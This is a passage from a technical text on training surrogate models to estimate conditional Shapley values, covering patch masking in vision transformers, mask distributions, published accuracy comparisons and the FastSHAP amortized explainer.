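Blocking leaks does not guarantee sensible predictions, because a classifier trained on complete images has not been trained on partial ones. Covert and colleagues tested seven ways of removing patches on three image datasets. ImageNette has ordinary photographs in ten classes, MURA has X-rays of bones and joints labeled normal or abnormal, and Oxford-IIIT Pets has photographs of 37 pet breeds.

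Five of the methods used the classifier without further training:

- attention masking before the softmax
- attention masking after the softmax
- setting the patch's pixels to zero
- setting the patch's token to zero
- replacing the patch with a random one from the dataset

The other two methods fine-tuned the classifier on masked images with the surrogate loss, one using attention masking and the other zeroed pixels. For each method, Covert and colleagues removed random patches and measured the KL divergence of the resulting prediction from the full-image prediction.

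Most methods did well with less than 25% of the patches missing, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. With more patches missing, the predictions of the five methods without fine-tuning moved further from the full-image predictions. The two fine-tuned versions did best at every number of missing patches and performed similarly to each other. Accuracy on the true labels followed a similar pattern.

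The lowest achievable loss rises as more patches are hidden, but it is the same for all seven methods, so the gaps between them reflect how far each one is from the conditional expectation. The fine-tuned versions had an advantage because their training minimized the same divergence that the test measures. After fine-tuning, attention masking and zeroing did about equally well, so for images the choice of masking format seems to matter much less than training the network on it.

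Zero is also less ambiguous for a patch than for a single feature. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels in three colors has 768 values, which are rarely all zero in an ordinary photograph, so a block of zeros can mark a patch as hidden. This is useful for convolutional networks, such as the image classifiers in *FastSHAP*, which need a filler because they have no attention weights to mask.

### Which observed sets to draw

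The training loop also needs a mask distribution. The four main choices all give observed sets of the same size the same probability, so they differ only in how often they draw each size $k$:

- **Shapley weights.** Frye and colleagues use the weights from the Shapley formula. For a given feature $i$, these add up to 1 over the sets without $i$, and every size from 0 to $d-1$ has probability $1/d$.
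- **Uniform size.** Covert and colleagues draw a size from 0 to $d$, all equally likely, and then choose that many patches at random.
- **Shapley kernel.** *FastSHAP* draws sizes from 1 to $d-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(d-k))$, which favors very small and very large sets.
- **Coin flips.** *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* hides each feature independently with probability 1/2, as do Richman and Wüthrich for their partly masked rows. All $2^d$ observed sets are then equally likely.

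Although the mask distribution does not change the optimum for the sets it draws, a real network fits common masks better than rare ones. The differences are small for a few features but enormous for the 196 patches of a typical vision transformer:

| Mask distribution | 10 or fewer of 196 patches visible | Empty set | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley weights | 5.6% | 0.5% | Never |
| Uniform size | 5.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
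| Shapley kernel | 25% | Never | Never |
| Coin flips | $2 \times 10^{-43}$ | $10^{-59}$ | $10^{-59}$ |

Coin flips leave 98 patches visible on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{196}/2 = 7$. More than 99% of the masks leave between 77 and 119 patches visible, and the loop will practically never draw a set of ten. But the Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, so nearly four-fifths of the weight falls on sizes outside this range. A surrogate trained with coin flips would have to extrapolate to those sizes. This is not a problem with eight features, the number in most of the comparative study's simulations, because about 3% of coin-flip masks then leave exactly one feature visible.

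*FastSHAP* also gives all subsets equal probability when it trains its evaluator, a separate masked-input model used to score explanations. For images divided into 196 regions, this means each region is hidden independently with probability 1/2, so nearly all training masks hide about half the image. Scoring, however, removes anywhere from none to all of the image.

The Shapley kernel instead favors masks that hide almost all patches or almost none. With 196 patches, about half of its masks leave at most ten patches visible or at most ten hidden. Exactly 98 patches are visible in 0.17% of masks, compared with 0.51% when all set sizes are equally likely. *FastSHAP* uses the kernel because its explainer draws sets of visible features from the same distribution during training, so the surrogate is trained most on the sets that the explainer will use.

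The Shapley formula gives another reason to draw small sets often. The value of patch $i$ alone, $v(\{i\})$, has a weight of $1/d$ in $\phi_i$, so any error in it changes $\phi_i$ by $1/d$ of that error. The sets of 98 patches that include $i$ have the same total weight, but it is spread over so many sets that independent errors would almost cancel. A similar argument applies to very large sets. The errors of a single network are not independent, however, so the surrogate still needs some training on medium-sized sets.

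The comparative study also uses paired sampling, which duplicates each batch of rows and gives the copies opposite masks, so a feature hidden in one copy is visible in the other. Every set remains equally likely, but the network learns from both halves of each row at once, which, according to the study, makes training more stable.

### The full and empty sets

The Shapley kernel never draws the full or the empty set, because $k(d-k)$ is zero for both and their weight would be infinite. The least-squares problem behind the kernel instead uses their values as exact constraints. By efficiency, the sum of the Shapley values depends only on the values of these two sets. If we train a surrogate only on kernel masks, its outputs for the full and empty sets are extrapolations. This also matters when training an explainer with *FastSHAP*, because every term of its loss includes $v(\varnothing)$.

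In the Shapley formula, $v(\varnothing)$ has a weight of $-1/d$ in every $\phi_i$, and the value of the full set has a weight of $+1/d$. An error in either value therefore shifts all the Shapley values by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a model with twelve features predicts a high income with an average probability of 0.24, but the surrogate outputs 0.30 when all features are hidden. Each Shapley value is then 0.005 too low, and their sum is 0.06 too low.

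The simplest remedy is to compute these two values without the surrogate. For the empty set, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* uses the average response in the training data. This approximates the average prediction, but the two can differ if $f$ is biased overall.

When the values with all features visible and with none visible are correct, errors that depend only on the number of visible features do not change the Shapley values. For example, the surrogate's outputs might be 0.02 too high whenever half the features are visible. This error affects all features equally, so it must change all the Shapley values by the same amount. That amount is zero because the Shapley values must still sum to the correct total.

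Richman and Wüthrich instead train the surrogate on both extremes. They use each of the $n$ rows three times: once complete, once fully masked and once with coin-flip masks. With $\mu_0$ for the average prediction and $\tilde{x}_i$ for row $i$ with its random mask, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{3n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\bigl(g(x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \bigl(g(m)-\mu_0\bigr)^2 + \bigl(g(\tilde{x}_i)-f(x_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

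The first term trains $g$ to reproduce $f$ on complete rows, and the second trains it to output the average prediction when all features are hidden. Using the average as the second term's target, instead of the individual predictions, removes the noise from the target without changing the optimum. Richman and Wüthrich also shuffle the three kinds of row together so that every small batch contains all of them.

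However, two-thirds of the training examples go to the two sets whose values we could compute without a surrogate. The extra examples make more sense if $g$ must serve as a single model for any set of features. Richman and Wüthrich also use $g$ to measure how much predictions worsen when one feature is removed from the full model, and this comparison is unreliable if $g$ does not match $f$ on complete rows.

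### Starting weights and training data

If $f$ is a neural network, the surrogate can start as a copy of it. The copy already matches $f$ on complete inputs, so it only has to learn to handle inputs with hidden features. Covert and colleagues did this because vision transformers are hard to train from scratch. They trained the classifiers for 25 passes through the data and the surrogates for another 50, at the same low learning rate. Richman and Wüthrich also recommend starting from $f$'s weights when the two networks have the same architecture, because it speeds up training.

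The surrogate $g$ can start from a copy of $f$'s weights even if it takes mask indicators as extra inputs. If the weights on those inputs start at zero, the indicators initially have no effect, and $g$ gives the same output as $f$ with the hidden features set to zero.

Copying requires access to $f$'s weights, and $f$ has to be a suitable network. Two of the tabular models in *FastSHAP* are ensembles of decision trees, which have no network weights to copy, so their surrogates are separate networks with two or three layers of 128 units. Frye and colleagues also trained separate networks, with two hidden layers, for thousands of passes through the data. For its image classifiers, *FastSHAP* starts both $f$ and $g$ from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The starting point doesn't change the optimum, but it can affect how close $g$ gets to it with limited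 training.

The choice of training rows can change the optimum, even if the rows come from the right population. Covert and colleagues trained the classifier, the surrogate and the explainer on the same images, and kept the test images for evaluation. But $f$ may have overfitted the training images. If so, its outputs on them are closer to the labels than its outputs on new images would be, and the surrogate learns from these unusual outputs.

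As an extreme case, suppose that $f$ has memorized the label of every training row but returns $x_1$ on new rows, and that the label is 1 in 80% of the training rows with $x_1 = 1$. When only $x_1 = 1$ is visible, the surrogate's targets average 0.8, but $f$ returns 1 on all such new rows. The surrogate has in effect learned from the labels, although its loss uses only $f$'s outputs. It would make $f$ look less confident than it is on new inputs, which are the ones people usually want to explain.

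Training the surrogate on rows that $f$ was not trained on avoids this distortion. Because distillation needs no labels, these can be unlabeled rows from the same population, which are often easier to get. If there are too few, we can at least compare $f$'s outputs on its training rows with those on new rows before deciding whether to reuse the training rows. The rows for checking the surrogate's loss should also come from outside $f$'s training data. Otherwise, a surrogate that has learned the distortion will look accurate because $f$'s outputs on those rows are distorted in the same way.

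## How accurate surrogates are

In practice, a surrogate only approximates the conditional expectation, and its error carries over into the explanations. Researchers measure this error differently on simulated and real data.

### Measuring the error

With simulated data, we can compare the estimated Shapley values with the true ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* does this with features drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. A formula then gives the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones, and averaging $f$ over enough samples from it (10,000, say) gives $v(S)$ almost exactly. The score is the mean absolute error (MAE) over $N$ test rows and $d$ features:

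$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\hat\phi_i(x^{(n)}) - \phi_i(x^{(n)})\bigr|.$$

With real data, nobody knows the true Shapley values. The usual substitute is the squared gap between $f(x)$ and the estimated value function $\hat v$ on held-out rows:

$$\text{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(f(x^{(n)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(n)})\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

For a surrogate, this is the squared-error training loss on new data, but the formula works for any estimate of $v(S)$. It includes the loss floor, so it ranks methods without showing exactly how far the best one is from $v$. Scores can still bound each method's distance from $v$. If one method scores 0.03 and another 0.02, then, ignoring sampling error in the test rows, the floor is between 0 and 0.02. The better method's mean squared distance from $v$ is therefore at most 0.02, and the worse method's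 is at least 0.01.

The score also measures error in $\hat v$, not in the Shapley values, and errors in $\hat v$ can cancel in the Shapley formula. In the comparative study's simulations, methods with a low $\text{MSE}_v$ also tended to have a low MAE for the Shapley values. The relationship was roughly linear, although the two measures did not rank the methods identically.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even on the same dataset, because $\text{MSE}_v$ depends on the weight given to each set of observed features. Frye and colleagues weight the sets as the Shapley formula does, while the comparative study weights them all equally. With 14 features, 82% of all sets contain between five and nine features, but those sets get only 36% of the weight in the Shapley formula.

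### Surrogate, autoencoder and splicing

Frye and colleagues made the original comparison of three ways to estimate $v(S)$: marginal removal (or splicing), a generative model called a variational autoencoder, and a surrogate. The autoencoder compresses each complete row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the row from them. A second encoder learns to predict those numbers from the visible features alone, so that the model can fill in the hidden features.

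They used the drug survey, measurements of abalone (a shellfish whose age the model has to predict), census records and black-and-white MNIST digits. These are the $\text{MSE}_v$ scores, with the standard deviation over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | Unknown |
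| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | Unknown |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | Unknown |

The surrogate had the lowest error on all four datasets. On the drug survey, where the lowest possible error is known, subtracting it gives a mean squared distance from the true value function of 0.0005 for the surrogate, 0.0100 for the autoencoder and 0.0198 for splicing. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 2 percentage points of predicted probability for the surrogate, 10 for the autoencoder and 14 for splicing.

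On MNIST, we can only bound the typical errors. The autoencoder's score is 0.0136 higher than the surrogate's, so the autoencoder's typical error is at least 12 percentage points. The surrogate's typical error could be anywhere from 0 to 11 percentage points.

The surrogate's advantage is unsurprising because its training minimizes this same error, while the autoencoder learns to reconstruct rows and never uses $f$ in training. Tuning does not explain the result, since Frye and colleagues tried only six combinations of settings for each surrogate and 192 for each autoencoder. Splicing is not designed to estimate the conditional expectation, so its poor scores show how far marginal and conditional removal diverge on these datasets.

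The surrogate's spread across runs was also about a ninth to a quarter of the autoencoder's. It needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations to estimate Shapley values with the same precision, because one call of $g$ replaces an average of $f$ over many sampled completions.

### One surrogate or a regression for every set

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* compares surrogates with the obvious alternative, a separate regression for each observed set, which Frye and colleagues did not test as a method for explaining individual predictions. The study's results are less favorable to surrogates. It also covers marginal removal, generative models, empirical methods and parametric methods. Empirical methods take the hidden values from training rows with similar visible values. Parametric methods assume a known family of distributions, such as the Gaussian,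 and sample the hidden features from it.

The simulations had eight features, 1,000 training rows and 250 rows to explain. The correlation between neighboring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and decreased between features farther apart. The models to explain ranged from plain linear regression to sums of curves with interactions, and the study repeated some experiments with a random forest as $f$.

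Parametric methods were usually the most accurate, but the simulated data matched their assumptions by design. Generative methods generally came next at low and moderate correlations. Separate regressions improved as the correlation rose and overtook the generative methods at 0.9. Surrogates were mostly less accurate than both the generative methods and the separate regressions.

On real data, the study fitted several types of regression both ways. In each cell below, the first number is the $\text{MSE}_v$ of the separate regressions and the second that of a single surrogate of the same type:

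| Type of regression | Abalone ($f$: projection pursuit) | Diabetes ($f$: linear) | Wine ($f$: random forest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.684 / 2.912 | 0.126 / 0.165 | 0.146 / 0.162 |
| Sum of one curve per feature | 1.298 / 2.611 | 0.126 / 0.168 | 0.124 / 0.145 |
| Projection pursuit | 1.169 / 1.548 | 0.126 / 0.136 | 0.129 / 0.149 |
| Random forest | 1.239 / 1.281 | 0.143 / 0.143 | 0.071 / 0.085 |
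| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 1.190 / 1.298 | 0.135 / 0.140 | 0.082 / 0.108 |

Projection pursuit regression adds up several smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. The separate regressions did better in every pairing except random forests on the diabetes data, where the result was a tie.

A linear example shows why the simpler surrogates do so badly. Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standardized Gaussians with correlation $\rho$. If only $x_1$ is visible, the best guess for $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$, so

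$$v(\{1\}) = (1+\rho)\,x_1, \qquad v(\{1,2\}) = x_1 + x_2.$$

The correct slope for $x_1$ is $1+\rho$ when $x_2$ is hidden and 1 when it is visible. Separate linear regressions can each have their own slope, but a single linear surrogate has only one slope for $x_1$, so it can't match both values when they differ. Mask indicators don't change this because they only shift the surrogate's output up or down. If $\rho = 0$, the two correct slopes are equal, and in the simulation with a linear $f$ and uncorrelated features, the linear surrogate was among the two most accurate methods.

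Interaction terms between the inputs let a linear surrogate's slopes depend on which other features are hidden. Olsen, Glad and colleagues report in *Supplement to A Comparative Study of Methods* that adding such terms on the diabetes data reduced the linear surrogate's error from 0.165 to 0.134. Higher-order terms reduced it to 0.128, close to the separate regressions' 0.126. Much of the gap between the linear surrogate and the separate regressions therefore comes from using too rigid a model for the surrogate. The gap is much smaller for flexible models such as random forests.

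Masking every row in every possible way can also make the training table too large. The study's version of the Adult census dataset has 30,000 training rows and 14 features, which gives 491 million masked rows. All the surrogates that needed the full table ran out of memory on a server with 768 GB. The neural surrogates avoided this problem by drawing masks at random.

### How good the neural surrogates were

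The study compared Frye and colleagues' neural surrogate with a new one that uses mask indicators, paired masks and a deeper network. The new surrogate was more accurate on every real dataset. The scoring may have helped it a little there, since it trains on all feature sets equally often and $\text{MSE}_v$ here weights them equally. But it was also more accurate in most simulations, which were scored by the error in the Shapley values themselves.

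On the abalone data with seven features, the new surrogate tied for first with 126 separate projection pursuit regressions, both at 1.169. The surrogate took almost four days of processor time, compared with about two minutes for the regressions.

The tie is also partly due to luck. Olsen and colleagues trained ten more of these surrogates from different starting weights, for half as many passes through the data. Their scores averaged 1.178, with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the best was 1.167. On the version with eight features, ten networks averaged 1.214, while the score reported in the comparison was 1.192. A gap of one or two hundredths between methods on abalone is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

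The surrogates did worse on Adult, where both were further from the conditional expectation than marginal removal, a method that ignores correlations. The new surrogate scored 0.045 and the study's version of Frye and colleagues' design scored 0.085, compared with 0.041 for marginal removal. Frye and colleagues had found the opposite on census data, with a different $f$, different training settings and different weights on the observed sets.

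Too little training does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Olsen and colleagues gave the new surrogate five times as many passes through the data, its error rose to 0.065, and with twenty times as many it fell to 0.037. For the best version, they started ten networks, kept the most accurate after 15 passes, and stopped training when the validation error had not improved for 150 passes. Its error was 0.030, close to the 0.026 of the best method, separate CatBoost regressions. With only 162 people in the test set, these numbers are rough, but they suggest that a surrogate can fail badly on one training run and do well on another. Computing the score of marginal removal on the same held-out rows is a useful check, since a surrogate that cannot beat it has probably not learned the correlations.

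Tuning can also make a surrogate worse. On the wine data, a random forest surrogate with default settings scored 0.075 after half an hour, while the tuned version scored 0.085 after 40 hours, even though the search included the defaults. One possible cause is that each wine appears 2,046 times in the masked table, always with the same target. If cross-validation puts some copies of a wine in the training part and others in the validation part, settings that memorize the wines will score well. Keeping all copies of a wine in the same part would prevent this.

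### Matching the surrogate to the model

The study's main practical advice is to use a regression of the same form as $f$. In the table above, the best separate regression on each dataset has the same form as the model it explains: projection pursuit for abalone, random forests for wine, and a linear model (tied with two others) for diabetes. CatBoost also performed best on Adult, where $f$ was a CatBoost model.

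This makes sense because $v(S)$ keeps much of the shape of $f$. If $f$ is linear and the features are Gaussian, averaging over the hidden features gives another linear function. A random forest jumps at certain thresholds, and a jump in a visible feature usually survives the averaging. Smooth models reproduce such jumps poorly. On wine, the new neural surrogate scored 0.130, much worse than the random forest surrogate's 0.085.

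The advice applies to surrogates as well as to separate regressions, but it has limits. The form of $v(S)$ is generally unknown even when the form of $f$ is known, and the regression must still be flexible enough to fit it. For the linear $f$ of the diabetes data, a single linear surrogate was worse than a neural one (0.165 against 0.135). In the simulations with a random forest as $f$, matching had only a tiny benefit. If $f$ is available only through a web interface, we may not know what form to match. In that case we can train several types of surrogate and keep the one with the lowest held-out error, since $\text{MSE}_v$ supports this kind of ranking.

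### Using a pre-trained model instead

Separate regressions are accurate, but fitting thousands of large models takes too long. Olsen and Christensen avoid the fitting with TabPFN, the pre-trained network that takes a table of examples as context. They tested four ways of using it:

- **Separate:** for each observed set, the context contains only the visible columns, with $f$'s outputs as targets.
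- **Direct:** the context contains complete rows, and only the row to predict has missing values. TabPFN handles these with its built-in method for missing data.
- **Augmented:** one context contains masked rows for every observed set, up to a limit of 50,000 rows.
- **Augmented by size:** there is one such context for each number of visible features.

They used the same datasets, test rows and original models as the comparative study. The table gives $\text{MSE}_v$ and total run time. The TabPFN rows are for a variant of version 2.5 that averages eight predictions, except that the last three rows use a single prediction on Adult.

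| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone, 8 features | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Adult, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 8.679 (1.4 min) | 9.144 (3.9 min) | 0.196 (38 s) | 0.145 (4 h) | 0.041 (1.2 h) |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 (2.6 h) | 1.180 (12 h) | 0.128 (22 min) | 0.093 (6 h) | 0.027 (5.5 days) |
| Best earlier separate regression | 1.169 (2.3 min) | 1.185 (3.6 min) | 0.126 (2 s) | 0.071 (9 h) | 0.026 (35 days) |
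| New neural surrogate | 1.169 (3.9 days) | 1.192 (2 days) | 0.135 (1.5 h) | 0.130 (24 h) | 0.045 (3.5 days) |
| TabPFN, separate | 1.136 (1.9 min) | 1.142 (3.9 min) | 0.125 (14 min) | 0.129 (29 min) | 0.029 (3 days) |
| TabPFN, direct | 5.074 (1.6 min) | 5.802 (3.5 min) | 0.445 (9 min) | 0.229 (19 min) | 0.072 (1.5 days) |
| TabPFN, augmented | 1.193 (1.2 h) | 1.193 (2.8 h) | 0.154 (11 h) | 0.145 (26 h) | 0.032 (1.6 days) |
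| TabPFN, augmented by size | 1.169 (1.1 h) | 1.179 (2.6 h) | 0.153 (10 h) | 0.139 (2.3 days) | 0.031 (1.5 days) |

The run times are not directly comparable. TabPFN's are elapsed times on a GPU, while the others are CPU times, and the Adult baselines ran on a different machine from the rest.

Using TabPFN separately was the most accurate method on the first three datasets. On wine and Adult, where $f$ consists of decision trees, it was less accurate than tree-based regressions, as expected from the advice about matching. The difference on Adult was small, and making one prediction instead of eight gave the same score of 0.029 in 11 hours.

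The wine result needs some caution because this variant of TabPFN also trained on real datasets, possibly including the ones used here. Olsen and Christensen expect little effect, because TabPFN would have learned to predict the labels, not $f$'s outputs. But wine is the only dataset on which this variant clearly beat version 2, which trained on synthetic data alone and scored 0.144.

Using TabPFN directly did much worse than marginal removal on the diabetes, wine and Adult datasets. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's synthetic training data rarely had entire columns missing. The context also contains only complete rows, so it has no examples of predicting without a column.

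The augmented version supplies such examples, but its 50,000 rows have to cover every observed set. Each set gets 197 rows with eight features, 24 with eleven and only three with fourteen. Using a separate context for each set size spreads the same number of rows over fewer sets. With eleven features, for example, each of the 462 sets of five features gets 108 rows instead of 24.

This split had mixed results in Olsen and Christensen's experiments, although they conclude that it consistently improves accuracy. It helped on both versions of abalone and made almost no difference on diabetes or Adult. On wine, it lowered the error from 0.145 to 0.139 for the variant in the table but raised it from 0.151 to 0.168 for version 2.

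With TabPFN, a single model for all observed sets is thus both slower and less accurate than applying TabPFN separately to each set. On the diabetes data, separate use took 14 minutes and the augmented version took 11 hours. TabPFN has no training runs to save, and the single model's larger context slows down every prediction. Olsen and Christensen suggest fine-tuning such a model on tables with whole columns missing, which would need to be done only once.

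None of these datasets has more than 14 features. For much larger inputs, where fitting separate regressions is not feasible, the comparative study recommends surrogates and autoencoders, but predicts that their accuracy will fall as the number of features grows.

### From errors in the surrogate to errors in the attributions

Shapley values are linear in $v$. If we write the surrogate's error on an observed set as $\delta(S) = g(x_S) - v(S)$, the error in the attribution of feature $i$ is the Shapley value of $\delta$:

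$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[\delta(S \cup \{i\}) - \delta(S)\bigr].$$

If $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $v$ on every observed set, each bracket is at most $2\varepsilon$ in size. The weights add up to 1, so no attribution is off by more than $2\varepsilon$. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which fits a compact model called a tensor network to values of $v(S)$, proves the same bound. The errors in $g$ usually partly cancel, and an attribution is off by the full $2\varepsilon$ only if $g$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ whenever feature $i$ is visible and too low by $\varepsilon$ whenever it is hidden.

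Return to the two binary features that agree in 90% of rows, with $f(x) = x_1$ and the row $(1,1)$. Suppose the surrogate outputs 0.8 instead of 0.9 when only $x_2$ is visible, and 0.95 instead of 1 when both are. Its other two values are correct. The attributions become

$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.5)+(0.95-0.8)\bigr] = 0.325, \qquad \hat\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8-0.5)+(0.95-1)\bigr] = 0.125,$$

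where the true values are 0.30 and 0.20. The largest error in $g$ is 0.1, so the bound allows attribution errors of up to 0.2. The actual errors are 0.025 and −0.075.

By linearity, we can trace each error separately. The error of −0.1 with only $x_2$ visible moves 0.05 of credit from the second feature to the first and leaves the sum unchanged. The error of −0.05 with both features visible lowers each feature's credit by 0.025. The credits therefore sum to 0.45, although $f$'s prediction is 0.50 above its average. They still satisfy efficiency for $g$, whose output rises from 0.5 with neither feature visible to 0.95 with both.

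If we replace $g$'s full-input output with $f(x) = 1$, the attributions become 0.35 and 0.15. Their sum is now correct, but the first is further from its true value than before. A correct sum therefore gives no information about the errors on the sets in between.

We cannot compute $\varepsilon$, because it is the worst error over all observed sets and we don't know the true values. But a similar bound holds for the root-mean-square error. If the average weights the observed sets as the Shapley formula does, and $f$ supplies the full-set value, the attributions' error is at most twice that of $g$. For Frye and colleagues' drug survey, the surrogate's root-mean-square error was about 0.022, so the attributions' error is at most about 0.045. The corresponding limits are 0.20 for the autoencoder and 0.28 for splicing.

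An average that weights all sets equally protects much less against attribution errors. Suppose that with 14 features, $g$ is off by 0.5 when only feature $i$ is visible and is otherwise perfect. This adds only 0.000015 to $\text{MSE}_v$ for that row, which would probably be lost in rounding. But the set $\{i\}$ has weight 1/14 in the Shapley formula, so feature $i$'s attribution is off by 0.036.

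Whether an error of that size matters depends on how large the attributions are. If a prediction is 0.5 above the average and the difference is divided among five features, each gets 0.1 on average, and an error of 0.02 makes little difference. With a hundred features, each gets only 0.005 on average. The error bound does not shrink as features are added, so a surrogate that is accurate to within 0.01 on every observed set could still get the order of most of those features wrong.

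## Training a fast Shapley explainer on a surrogate, and what it costs

With a surrogate, each $v(S)$ takes one call to $g$, but a Shapley explanation still combines many of these values. For an image with 196 patches, sampling methods can need more than 100,000 calls to explain one prediction accurately. An amortized explainer moves this work into training, so each explanation takes a single forward pass.

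*FastSHAP* trains the surrogate on masked inputs, freezes it, and then trains the explainer. For randomly drawn observed sets $S$, the explainer learns attributions that add up as closely as possible to the frozen surrogate's values $v(S)$. The original model $f$ is used only to train the surrogate.

### From a least-squares problem to a training loss

The obvious way to train an explainer is to compute the Shapley values of many inputs and use them as targets, but those values are exactly what takes too long to compute. *FastSHAP* avoids this with a result from 1988, which characterizes the Shapley values of one input as the solution to a least-squares problem:

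$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d}\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

The sets $S$ of visible features are drawn from the Shapley kernel, which favors very small and very large sets. Each feature gets one number, chosen so that the sum over the visible features predicts $v(S)$ as well as possible, subject to the efficiency constraint.

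We can check this on the two binary features that agree in 90% of rows, with $f(x) = x_1$ and the row $(1,1)$. The value function was 0.5 with nothing visible, 1 with only $x_1$ visible, 0.9 with only $x_2$ visible and 1 with both. With two features, the kernel draws the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ equally often, so the quantity to minimize is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5 - \phi_1)^2 + (0.4 - \phi_2)^2\bigr].$$

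Without the constraint, the solution would be 0.5 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9 instead of 0.5. The constraint subtracts half of the 0.4 excess from each value, which gives 0.30 and 0.20, the Shapley values we found from the two orderings.

KernelSHAP, the sampling method that Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, solves this problem from scratch for every input, using a random sample of observed sets. *FastSHAP* instead makes the attributions the output of a network with weights $\theta$ and averages the same squared error over the data:

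$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{X,y}(S) - v_{X,y}(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(X, y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $y$ is the class whose probability we want to explain, with all classes equally likely, and $v_{x,y}(S)$ is the surrogate's probability for class $y$ given $x_S$.

Each term in this loss uses only two surrogate outputs and the explainer's attributions, so computing it doesn't require knowing the Shapley values. A single observed set gives little information about the correct attributions, but the average loss over all sets is smallest when the attributions are the Shapley values. With efficiency enforced, a flexible enough explainer with enough data outputs exact Shapley values at its optimum. The loss does not reach zero there, because sums of attributions usually cannot match $v$ on every set. In the example,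 the correct values 0.30 and 0.20 miss both targets by 0.2, so the lowest possible loss is 0.04.

The explainer needs the surrogate's outputs as targets, even though the surrogate itself learns from $f(x)$. Training on $f(x)$ works for $g$ because $g$ does not receive the hidden features and has to average over them. The explainer receives the complete input, so with $f(x)$ as the target it would not have to average. Its target would be the same for every observed set, and the best solution would divide the prediction's distance from the average equally among all features. In the example, both features would get 0.25, and in a model with a hundred features each would get 1% of the credit, regardless of how $f$ depends on them.

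The surrogate also makes the second stage much faster. If we draw 32 observed sets per training input, marginal removal with 100 background rows takes 3,200 calls of $f$ per input, while a surrogate takes 32 calls of $g$.

### Enforcing efficiency and reducing noise

A network's raw outputs rarely add up to the required total. *FastSHAP* corrects them by dividing the gap equally among the features:

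$$\phi_i \;\leftarrow\; \phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j\Bigr).$$

This normalization moves the attributions to the nearest point with the correct sum. The Shapley values also have that sum, so by the Pythagorean theorem the step never increases the distance from them. It can still make a single attribution less accurate. If the explainer outputs 0.40 and 0.20 in the example, normalization gives 0.35 and 0.15. The squared distance from the correct values falls from 0.010 to 0.005, but the second attribution, which was correct, is now 0.05 too low.

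Normalizing both during and after training gave more accurate explainers than normalizing only afterwards. In principle, normalizing afterwards should be enough, because the unconstrained solution of the least-squares problem differs from the Shapley values by the same amount for every feature, as in the example, where both values were 0.2 too high. On census data, the average distance from the Shapley values was 0.023 with normalization throughout, 0.041 with normalization only afterwards and 0.050 with none. On data about company bankruptcies, the distances were 0.030, 0.041 and 0.041. Adding a loss term that penalizes the gap generally made the results worse.

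For images, *FastSHAP* uses neither the normalization nor the penalty, so nothing guarantees that an image's attributions add up to the change in its prediction. If the explainer were otherwise perfect, this would shift all attributions for an image and class by the same amount, which would keep the regions in the correct order but could change the signs of their attributions.

The other refinements reduce the noise in each training step. The explainer outputs attributions for all classes at once, so the loss can cover every class. Training also uses several observed sets per input instead of one, with 32 to 64 in the tabular experiments. Paired sampling follows each set with its complement. The Shapley kernel gives a set and its complement the same probability, so pairing does not change the solution. For any given number of sets above one, pairing made the explainer more accurate on all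 four tabular datasets.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Those datasets are the census records (12 features), a bank's marketing campaign (17), online news articles (60) and the bankruptcy data (96). To measure accuracy, *FastSHAP* ran KernelSHAP to convergence with the same surrogate and treated the result as the correct Shapley values. It then counted how many model evaluations per input the sampling methods needed to get as close to these values as one forward pass of the explainer. On the census, news and bankruptcy data, the counts were:

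| Sampling method | Evaluations to match the explainer |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250–1,000 |
| Random feature orderings | 300–1,000 |
| Orderings in opposed pairs | 200–500 |

The explainer's advantage on the census data is less impressive than it looks in the table. Twelve features allow only 4,096 possible sets of observed features, so we could compute exact Shapley values with a few times as many evaluations as KernelSHAP needed for an approximation. With 60 or 96 features, exact calculation is infeasible, and the explainer saves far more work.

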